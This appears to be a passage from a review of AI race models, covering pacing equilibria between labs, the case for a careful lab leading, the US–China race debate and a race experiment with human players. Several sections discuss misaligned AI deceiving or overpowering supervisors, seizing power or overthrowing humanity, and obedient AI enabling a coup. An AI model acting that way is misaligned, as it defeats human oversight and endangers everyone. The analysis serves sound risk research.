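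In the model, the race would also slow if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would not win the prize. All the labs would share one frontier, and each lab's research would affect the hazard and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh danger against delay as the whole group would, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement.

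Real open-source releases fall well short of this. Labs publish late and keep some research private, which restores their head start, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish. More fundamentally, Gan interprets catastrophe as misalignment, so the calculation leaves out misuse. Publishing every advance would also help people who want to do harm, and that could cancel the benefit of a slower race.

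### When two companies can restrain each other

The labs in Gan's model choose a pace and stick to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).

The companies share a safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle given its safety research and institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the more capable company gets further above the threshold. If the companies pause when capability is already too high, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. In this model, pacing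 means developing at speed g, so that capability rises as fast as the threshold.

The companies care only about profit. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Whether they race depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The table gives the conditions in general and for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

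| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

A "low" hazard here can still add up to a high total risk. Two companies that race forever under a constant hazard of 0.3 will eventually have a disaster. They race anyway because they discount the future heavily and want the profits that come before the disaster.

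Suppose two companies are tied at the threshold and the discount rate is r = 3. If both pace, each company's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.40 times its current rate of profit. If both race with an effective hazard of 0.9, they are worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or about 0.345 times that rate, so both companies do better if both pace. With a hazard of 0.3, the value when both race rises to about 0.435, and both do better if both race.

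This comparison shows which future the two companies would prefer if they could choose together, but it doesn't settle what they will do, because an equilibrium depends on what each could gain by changing its own behavior alone. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing and racing are both equilibria. If both companies are pacing, one that broke away would start a race that leaves it worse off. If a company expects its rival to race whatever happens, it gains only a short period of safety by slowing down, and it loses its lead. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader that starts at the threshold, slightly ahead, gets 0.340 if it paces until its rival catches up and then races, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. Two companies could therefore stay in a race that both would like to leave, only because each expects the other to continue.

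Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead in return for mutual restraint. In the equilibrium they construct, a company that is behind races until it draws level, while a leader that chooses restraint waits for it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a lead let a lab take more precautions and still win. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for the other company would take too long and be too dangerous to be worthwhile, so the leader keeps racing.

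A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, which is the opposite of Tan's result. The danger depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, and a leader can reduce it by stopping. Faster safety progress and more patient companies also make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises steadily from zero above the threshold, racing can be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance.

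This kind of restraint requires each company to see what the other is doing. Labs' internal models are usually ahead of their released ones, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A company that cheats can race for the whole delay before anyone responds, and it keeps the lead it has built.

In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is an equilibrium under the model's formulas only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. These units do not correspond to months or years. With a longer delay, the companies would still be better off if both paced, but each would gain by secretly racing. Above the upper limit in the table, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the delay, and below the lower limit it cannot be one however short the delay.

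Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, secrecy made races safer, but labs chose only once, so they could not use information to reward restraint or respond to cheating.

The model leaves out some serious obstacles. Both companies in it know exactly where the safety threshold is, while real labs disagree about how dangerous their systems are. A lab that thought the threshold was higher could look like a cheat to its rival even if it sincerely believed it was pacing. The model also includes only two companies. With six, one that refused to slow down could set off a race among the others.

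### Why the models disagree about slowing down alone

| Model | What happens when one lab slows down | The assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Its rivals slow down too | The rivals believe the commitment |
| Gan | Its rivals slow down somewhat, or speed up | Each lab keeps one pace for the whole period |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both pace from then on, or the leader loses its lead for nothing | Each company watches the other and can respond |
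| Tan | Its rival deploys first | The catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys |

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their different assumptions about what a lab can promise. In Gan's model, the lab that slows down will stay slow whatever its rivals do, so they lose nothing by continuing to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, each company in effect offers to pace as long as the other does, so if one accelerates, the other stops pacing. A lab that wanted to influence its rivals would do better to make this conditional promise, but only if it could see their unreleased work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' optimistic result holds only if rivals believe a company's commitment even though the company may later want to break it.

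The disagreement also depends on whether slowing down makes anyone safer. In Tan's model, a rival's deployment is just as dangerous as one's own, so a lab that holds back gives up the prize without reducing the danger. In Gan's model, each lab contributes part of the total hazard, and a careful lab removes most of its own share even if no other lab follows. Tan's assumption is more plausible if a single system will determine the whole outcome, and Gan's is more plausible if several labs will run dangerous systems at the same time.

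None of these models can show whether it matters who leads, because the labs in them are nearly identical. The labs may differ in capability, or one may have made a commitment, but none has values that would make it more careful than the others given the same opportunities, or more trustworthy after winning. The cautious government project is a partial exception, since its aim differs from that of its competitors.

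Gan's figures allow a rough comparison for anyone thinking of founding a careful lab. If the careful lab replaces one of three racing labs, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If it joins two racing labs, the chance rises from 53% to 57%. Part of that increase arises because the model assigns each lab half the hazard when there are two labs and a third when there are three, but adding the careful lab still does not lower the risk. In both cases the careful lab does almost no capability research and finishes far behind the others, so the comparison doesn't cover a careful lab that takes the lead.

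## The argument that a careful leader makes AGI safer

People who found, fund or join a lab because they distrust its rivals think it would help a great deal to have a careful lab in front. Their argument needs six premises:

1. Some labs take more care than others.
2. The leader will be far enough ahead to slow down and still finish first.
3. It will spend that time on safety.
4. The extra time will make its AGI substantially safer.
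5. Rivals will not cancel the gain by building a dangerous AGI soon afterwards.
6. The leader will stay careful when competition is fierce.

If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 26%. That makes the argument look weaker than it is, because most of the premises can be partly true. For example, a two-month lead still helps, though less than a six-month lead.

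### Which labs are careful

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defends this argument in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He imagines a lab that is at least moderately competitive and much more worried about misalignment than its peers. He thinks the conventional wisdom about which labs are "good actors" carries some information, but he knows of no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a lab's leaders. Until AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, a careful lab and a careless one can both say, and believe, that they must move fast and raise money now so that they can do good later.

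Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder and has significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later joined Anthropic himself.

The argument only requires a careful lab to reduce the risk somewhat. Alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, can succeed partially, so a lab that applies even basic measures thoroughly may face a lower risk than one that skips them. But worrying more about safety doesn't guarantee better methods. The critique *Anthropic and Dario's dream* describes Anthropic as honest about wanting to be responsible but deeply mistaken about how hard the problem is. It argues that developing AI gradually, testing it and studying its inner workings will not produce a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Published comparisons of the labs' practices can show which labs take more precautions,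 but not whether those precautions would work.

### A lead that rivals can't steal

A lead of several months could be worth more than it sounds, because the leader would have AI workers before anyone else. Karnofsky expects that the leader could use the first roughly human-level systems to do huge amounts of alignment research. Measurement can partly settle whether labs get leads that long, but a lead that exists while every lab is advancing could disappear once the leader stops.

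A leading lab could lose its lead through theft. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a five-level scale of security for AI companies, where a company at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put the companies at level two or three and think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would bring them to four or five. A government that stole the leader's model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, could catch up at once if it knew how to use them. Rivals can also close part of the gap, legally or otherwise, by training their own models on the leader's answers, which is called distillation.

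Karnofsky is less pessimistic. He argues that imperfect security could make each theft attempt take months, and that a thief might also need the software and working procedures around the model to benefit fully from it. On his account, theft would shorten a lead but might not end it.

A government could also respond to a rival's lead with sabotage or missiles. If it expected the leader to gain the power to dominate everyone else, it would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres before that happened. That reason grows stronger as the lead looks more decisive, so a leader that wants time for safety work benefits from not appearing close to winning.

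The largest leads would probably come from recursive self-improvement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rapid self-improvement also makes it easier to lose control of the systems. A leader could be two years ahead, measured at the old pace of progress, and still have only weeks to understand each new model. Its lead would help only if it could stop the self-improvement, and stopping would let its rivals start to catch up.

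### Spending the lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead for extra alignment work. The same reasoning applies to a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, quotes this passage and objects that whoever has the lead must also want to use it that way. They see little sign that the current US administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

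A lab can also use a lead to win customers or get further ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on superintelligence alignment, and note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

Even a leader willing to pause has a difficult choice about when to do it, because each pause uses up some of its lead. If a lab is six months ahead and pauses for four months to check a model, it has only two months left when it reaches the next model, which is more capable and possibly more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that misalignment and misuse could cause a catastrophe long after the first AGI, as systems and the people controlling them change. A leader would therefore have to decide when a pause is most valuable without knowing how many dangerous stages remain.

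In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outside critic thinks Anthropic means to secure a lead over China, perhaps slow down briefly as models become dangerous, and then build superintelligence and use it to solve many of the remaining problems. The critic found no clear account of what would happen after that.

### What the extra months could achieve

Karnofsky suggests that a leading lab could improve its training so that models have few opportunities to score well by deceiving or overpowering their supervisors. It could also train them on so many staged chances to seize power that they could not tell a real chance from a fake one. If this research failed, the lab could use its AI workers to produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, which might persuade others to stop. He finds it plausible that aligning the first roughly human-level systems will be easy,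 but also that it will be fiendishly hard.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the value of time with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Like Fudenberg and Koh's model, it sets a limit on the capability that is safe to develop, but in Carlsmith's model each developer has its own limit, which its safety research raises. Tests can show a lab that it is about to cross its limit, but this is of little use if competition prevents the lab from stopping.

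They use this model to argue against racing, but it also shows why a lead could be valuable, since a lab with a secure lead can stop without being overtaken. But a lab usually has to race to get the lead. Racing makes it somewhat less able to stop in the early stages and more able to stop later, which is worthwhile only if the later stages are the dangerous ones and the lead lasts until then.

People who favour speed often argue that safety research advances mainly when researchers have stronger models to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the pace still matters. If racing doubles the pace, each generation of models is the best available for half as long, so researchers learn less from it before a more dangerous one replaces it.

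Some safety work could even increase the danger. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough to benefit society. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release would benefit the developer by 10 and society as a whole by 20, while a catastrophe would harm the developer by 100 and society by 1,000. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. Safety work that cut the risk from 12% to 6% would lead the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back, and society would be worse off. A careful leader avoids the valley only if it considers the harm to everyone else as well as to itself.

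### If nobody can control superintelligence

The most radical objection is that care makes almost no difference to the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to develop goals that conflict with human ones, and to win the conflict easily. On their view, who leads the race determines only who causes the disaster, so the useful response is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

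Their claim is about present techniques, so it would not apply to a leader that used its spare time to find much better ones. They disagree with Karnofsky mainly about what a lab could learn in the months before it had to act, and how reliably it could tell that it had learned enough.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A careful leader could make a difference before then, since weaker systems might help people solve alignment or reveal that it is beyond them.

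The philosopher William MacAskill also rejects near-certain doom. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book argues that nobody can be more than 90% confident that things will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin if everyone races. MacAskill replies that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He wants people to try many remedies at once and thinks the book comes closer to relying on a single one.

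Who leads matters more when labs differ widely in their chance of causing a catastrophe. If every lab's chance is between 97% and 99%, choosing the safest lab lowers the risk by at most two percentage points. If the chances range from 5% to 30%, it lowers the risk by up to 25 points. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance may therefore have more reason to care who leads than someone who considers it almost inevitable.

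### What rivals do next

Even if one lab builds a safe AGI, another could build an unsafe one a few months later. Karnofsky separates the problem of making the first powerful systems safe from the "deployment problem", which is stopping other people from deploying dangerous ones afterwards. He hopes that careful developers, helped by their own AIs, will come to outnumber careless ones and be able to slow or stop them.

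The leader could help by sharing what it has learned. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures that others might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later impose, and collect data about what advanced AI can do. The company could do all of this without finishing first, but it would have to share its work, and a good alignment method could be among its most valuable trade secrets, especially if customers would pay more for an AI they could trust.

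The argument also depends on how many labs must be careful. Rendall and colleagues warn that if developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone. This is most worrying if attack is easier than defence. An aligned AI might be unable to protect people from a pathogen released by a misaligned one, even if the aligned AI were somewhat more capable. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but not the right default guess. If he is right, one careful leader could protect people from several careless followers for a time.

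He does not expect those followers to slow down voluntarily. He told his interviewer, Wiblin, that if Anthropic announced a slowdown, rivals would think "now we have a better chance of winning" and would also find it easier to recruit. In the *Playbook*, he says that most people pushing AI forward either do not believe in the existential risk or do not care about it. A lab whose leaders see no danger has no reason to match another lab's restraint, even if it can verify it.

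This gives a careful lab a reason to stay in the race, but it also suggests that staying in may not be enough. If rivals ignore a slowdown, the leader has to make its own systems safe and then limit what the others can do before they catch up. It would probably need a government's help, because a company cannot lawfully stop its competitors.

### Careful under pressure

A shorter lead leaves a lab less room for caution, so its behavior with a comfortable lead is weak evidence of how it would behave without one.

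Karnofsky suggests that a careful lab could reduce the pressure by holding back any model more advanced than those its rivals have already released, and he thinks it could still make large profits. Its safety researchers would have strong models to study, while its products would do little to speed up the race. But a lab that does this must pay for frontier research without selling the best results, and a rival that releases sooner will earn money it can put into its next model.

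The commitment also has to last as the lab succeeds and grows. Staff who joined a small research group to work on safety may be outnumbered by people who joined a fast-growing company. The founders can write rules early on to protect the original purpose, such as giving an outside body the power to appoint directors. Such rules are stronger evidence of commitment than good intentions, though the people who wrote them can often change them.

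### An obedient AI and the people who control it

Solving alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The other four are someone using an obedient AGI to dominate the world, a country starting a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, repeated disruptions causing society to collapse, and people gradually handing control to AI systems because each person finds it convenient. Even if alignment were solved perfectly, the risk of someone misusing an obedient AGI would still depend on who leads the race.

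*Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or group whose wishes the AI follows. If the principal wants to do harm, a better-aligned AI makes that easier because it carries out the plan faithfully. A lab that reduces the chance of losing control of its AI could therefore increase the chance that its own leaders abuse that control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a small group could use AI to take over. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running, and engineers to maintain the weapons and networks. Any of them could refuse or warn others. If obedient AI systems did most of this work, a few people could take over without needing many others to cooperate.

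The head of the leading lab would be unusually well placed to try to seize power. They might have access to more capable models than any government, and could order changes to them that few people inside the company understood. Ministries and armed forces could adopt these models as ordinary products, unaware that they had been trained to be loyal to one person. An elected government that took over the lab would have similar opportunities, which is why Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

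A lab could train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including its own executives. Outsiders would need a way to check that the training had worked and that nobody had made a private version without it. Such checks conflict with the secrecy that protects a lab's lead from thieves. Letting fewer people see the most powerful model makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice an abuse. A good record on preventing misalignment is not evidence of how a lab would handle this conflict.

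### One Western project or several

Some people propose settling who leads by combining the AGI work of the United States and its allies in a single project. In this debate, "centralised" means that one project does all the initial training of the most powerful models, so several companies working under strict common rules would not count.

A single project would end the race among Western labs and could combine their chips and researchers, which might give it a longer lead over everyone else. It would also leave fewer places to steal from. With several labs, the most reckless one could undo the caution of the others.

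People who favour several projects answer that one good lab could also make the others safer. It could find a reliable alignment method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AIs that seek power, or show that a safe product can make money. Other companies would then find it harder to claim that safety was impractical. Several labs would also watch and compete with each other, so no group would have sole control of an overwhelmingly powerful technology.

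One side focuses on the chance that at least one lab fails, and the other on the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each lab independently has a 20% chance of building a dangerously misaligned AGI and otherwise builds an aligned one. Going from one lab to five raises the chance of at least one misaligned AGI from 20% to 67%, and the chance of at least one aligned AGI from 80% to more than 99.9%. More labs are better if one aligned AGI can contain the misaligned ones, and worse if one misaligned AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe. Real labs use similar methods, so their failures would probably be correlated, and five labs would differ less from one than these figures suggest.

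Whether one lab's good example outweighs the harm from a bad lab may change over time. It does while AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe alone, but the balance could reverse once a single system can design weapons that could kill most people. A compromise is to have two or three projects rather than six, which is enough for each to check the others. The argument for a careful leader becomes much more important if there is only one project, because there would be no second lab to correct a bad choice.

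### When founding a careful lab lowers the risk

A founder who accepts all six premises must still ask whether adding another competitor does more harm than good. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let R be the average chance of catastrophe if one of the existing labs wins, r the chance of catastrophe if the new lab wins, and q the new lab's chance of winning. Let d be the amount by which the new lab's entry raises R, for example because its rivals now spend less time on testing.

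Without the new lab, the total risk is R. With it, the total risk is

qr + (1 − q)(R + d).

The new lab lowers the risk if this is less than R, which simplifies to

q(R − r) > (1 − q)d.

The left side is the benefit of sometimes having a safer winner, and the right side is the harm from making every other winner more dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% if a rival builds AGI first and 12% if a careful lab does, and that the careful lab has a 25% chance of winning if it enters the race. Its chance of winning lowers the total risk by 0.25 × 8, or 2 percentage points. Since a rival still wins 75% of the time, entry helps only if it raises the risk from a rival's win by less than 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.7 points. If entry raises that risk by 1 point, the total risk falls from 20% to 18.75%, but if it raises it by 4 points, the total rises to 21%.

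With R still at 20%, the next table shows how many percentage points the new lab could add to the rivals' risk before its entry did more harm than good.

| New lab's chance of winning | Its risk is 18% | Its risk is 12% | Its risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |

A slightly safer lab with a small chance of winning has almost no margin for error. The margin shrinks further if competition makes the new lab less careful too, because r must be the lab's risk in the race it actually joins. If competitive pressure raises r from 12% to 17% in the original example, the largest tolerable d falls from 2.7 points to 1 point.

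It also matters which lab the new one displaces. Suppose two existing labs are equally likely to win, one with a 10% risk and the other with a 30% risk, so the average is 20%. A new lab with a 12% risk gains a 25% chance of winning, all of it taken from one of the two, and d is zero. If it displaces the reckless lab, the total risk falls to 15.5%. If it displaces the careful one, the total risk rises to 20.5%, even though the new lab is safer than average. A new lab could easily displace the careful one if it recruits its staff and donors from the most safety-minded lab in the field.

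d could also be negative, if rivals copy the new lab's safety measures. With a q of only 5% and a d of −2 points, the total risk falls from 20% to 17.7%, and almost all of that drop comes from the new lab's influence on the other labs. Karnofsky's case depends heavily on this effect. His policy of holding back the most advanced models would also help keep d small.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the harm was large. The essay follows eight people, most of whom worked on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before they founded, led or advised Anthropic. It finds no safety breakthrough, at Anthropic or earlier, that could justify the speed-up they caused. Part of that speed-up came before Anthropic existed, so that part does not belong in the inequality as a harm of founding the company. But it is evidence about whether the same people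 would be likely to keep d small.

A commenter in the discussion of *When AI Builds Itself* reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. If catastrophe is almost certain, a careful lab should stop, and if there is no danger, it may as well race. Racing to reduce the risk makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe is somewhere in between, and only if the lab has better alignment methods and cares more about alignment than its competitors. In the inequality, R and r are both close to 100% when catastrophe is almost certain, so a better winner reduces the risk very little.

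The argument is weak because founders estimate these risks themselves. Four labs could each believe that their own risk (r) is 12% and everyone else's (R) is 20%, and each would conclude that it should race. At least three of them would be wrong about some lab's risk. A founder who wants a more trustworthy answer could ask people with no stake in the company to estimate r, and could check whether racing would still make sense if r were close to R.

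The inequality also assumes that someone will certainly build AGI and that the new lab does not affect when that happens. If the lab's entry brings AGI forward by a year, people lose a year in which they could improve safety methods or agree to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still prevent superintelligence, so for them that lost time could be the main harm of founding any lab.

### The argument about China

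The best-known version of "a worse actor would win" is that if American labs slow down, China will take the lead. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) is its main defence. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and he fears that authoritarian rulers could use it to conquer the world and exert total control at home. He thinks that once the Chinese Communist Party takes AGI seriously, it will have a clear path to competing unless American labs greatly improve their security. He also argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that the greatest risks come from a tight race.

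In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander agrees that if AI is as important as believers in superintelligence think, it matters that the free world gets it first. But he thinks safety measures would affect the American lead so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This argument about safety measures would not by itself justify a long halt. A government could require tests that delay each model by days and still refuse to stop development for years.

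Other critics dispute what China wants. *China Derangement Syndrome* grants that the Communist Party rejects limited government and exercises highly invasive control over business, speech and religion, but objects that Americans assume, without evidence, that the party would impose its system on other countries. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that it is. They add that the United States has allowed sales of advanced chips to China under some conditions, which is odd if it believes it is in a race for survival.

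These points describe the present, but Aschenbrenner was predicting what China will do once it changes its mind. A country that isn't racing now could start, particularly if it sees its rival pulling away. The critics reply that American racing would make China more likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two powers. The numbers below are one power's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

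| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

By the supporters' figures, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because of the catastrophic risks, and to racing alone because they doubt that being first brings lasting dominance. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate its rival, and theft or sabotage could keep it from getting that far ahead.

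Under their revised figures, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. The argument for restraint also needs the claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. If the rival would race with probability a when the country races, and b when it holds back, racing is worth 3 − 2a and holding back is worth 3 − 3b. Restraint is then better if b is less than two thirds of a. For example, if China would race 90% of the time when the United States races, the United States should hold back only if doing so would cut that chance below 60%. Different payoffs would give a different threshold, but the answer would still depend on how much one country's choice influences the other's.

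Countries can increase that influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour agreements on testing and on limits to development, with inspections to detect cheating and penalties to deter it. They also consider a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. This could give countries more time, but it could also lead to war if one side misread the other's progress. Better algorithms would also eventually let countries build advanced AI without large data centres, which are easy to attack.

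The remaining disagreement is about which disaster to fear more. One commenter on *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* guesses that Anthropic's leaders rate the risk from misalignment about five times lower than the commenter does, and the risk from totalitarian regimes about twice as high. To use invented numbers, suppose the commenter thinks racing with China adds 10 points of misalignment risk and removes 4 points of totalitarian risk, for a net increase of 6 points. If the leaders divided the first figure by five and doubled the second, they would get 2 points added and 8 removed, and would conclude that racing reduces total risk by 6 points.

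## Experiments with people and simulation games

Whether restraint is worthwhile depends partly on how much one competitor's choice changes another's. Modelers can only assume the size of this effect, but researchers have tried to observe it by having people compete in small artificial races. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran one such experiment and reported it in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

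The predictions the researchers registered before collecting the data failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict how they played. The finding in the paper's title comes from patterns the researchers looked for after seeing these results.

### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company competing for "technological supremacy" and in every round chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself:

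| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan for a known final round.

Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of a setback, in which a winning player would lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no such risk, and a winner's setback did not reduce their earnings.

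The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each in every group. The last column shows what each could expect if both always chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | People | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

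In the two riskier groups, players chose Unsafe more than half the time, though both would have done much better if they had always chosen Safe. One reason may be that a player could win by taking very little risk. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. Even in the 90% group, a single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead with a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie.

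The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe more often, which suggests that people do respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the groups played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

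### How players responded to each other

The clearest of the later findings is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after the rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.640). If such a player would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after the rival's Safe move, they would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

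Some of this may not be a response to the rival. If both players in a pair are bold, each one's Unsafe choices will predict the other's even if neither pays attention to what the other does. The type of regression the researchers registered in advance gives each pair its own baseline, which removes some of this effect. In that version the coefficient falls to 0.282, so the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

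The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker. In one regression that controlled for each player's first choice, every step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without that control, the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). The estimate also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead appeared to make another Unsafe choice slightly more likely in the same regression.

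A player's position is also hard to separate from their character. A player gets one step ahead by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival, so whoever is behind has necessarily played more cautiously so far. If being ahead makes people more careful, that would fit the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that a larger lead permits more safety, but this experiment only slightly supports that prediction.

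Players probably do respond to their rivals, but the response may be too weak to make restraint worthwhile. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game between two powers, holding back was the better choice only if it cut the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. A fall from 65% to 50% is a cut of less than a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two games have different payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their coefficients describe associations, not the effect of one move on the next.

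The experiment can't show how much competition affects real labs. Every player had a rival, so the researchers couldn't compare their caution with that of people working alone. The result also depends on a particular set of payoffs and a £2 prize. A lab's executives have far more at stake and answer to boards, regulators and customers. The experiment does show that people can fall into a pattern of mutual risk-taking even when it costs them money, and that a taste for risk is not needed to explain it.

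### The simulation behind the experiment

The task is based on an evolutionary game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated on a computer in *To regulate or not*. In such games, simulated players copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread. Players could always be Safe, always be Unsafe, or start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Unsafe developers worked 1.5 times as fast, but those who always chose Unsafe had a chance p of losing everything in a disaster. When the prize was close and worth far more than ordinary income, the outcome depended on p. Because of the extra speed, developers earned more if all were Unsafe than if all were Safe when 1.5 × (1 − p) was greater than 1, which means p was below 33%. Safe strategies spread only if p was above 78%. The range between those values was a "dilemma zone", where all developers would earn more if all were Safe,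 but Unsafe behavior spread because an Unsafe developer always beat a Safe one to the prize.

A risk of 60% is inside the dilemma zone and a risk of 90% is above it, so going by the simulation, people should behave very differently at the two levels. They didn't, but the experiment had a much smaller prize than the simulation and no fixed finishing line. Many players chose Unsafe in the first round and then responded to their rival, which none of the three simulated strategies did. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies the rival. The new model reproduced the broad pattern in the data, but they built it after seeing how people played. It also fitted best when earnings had only a weak influence on which strategies spread.

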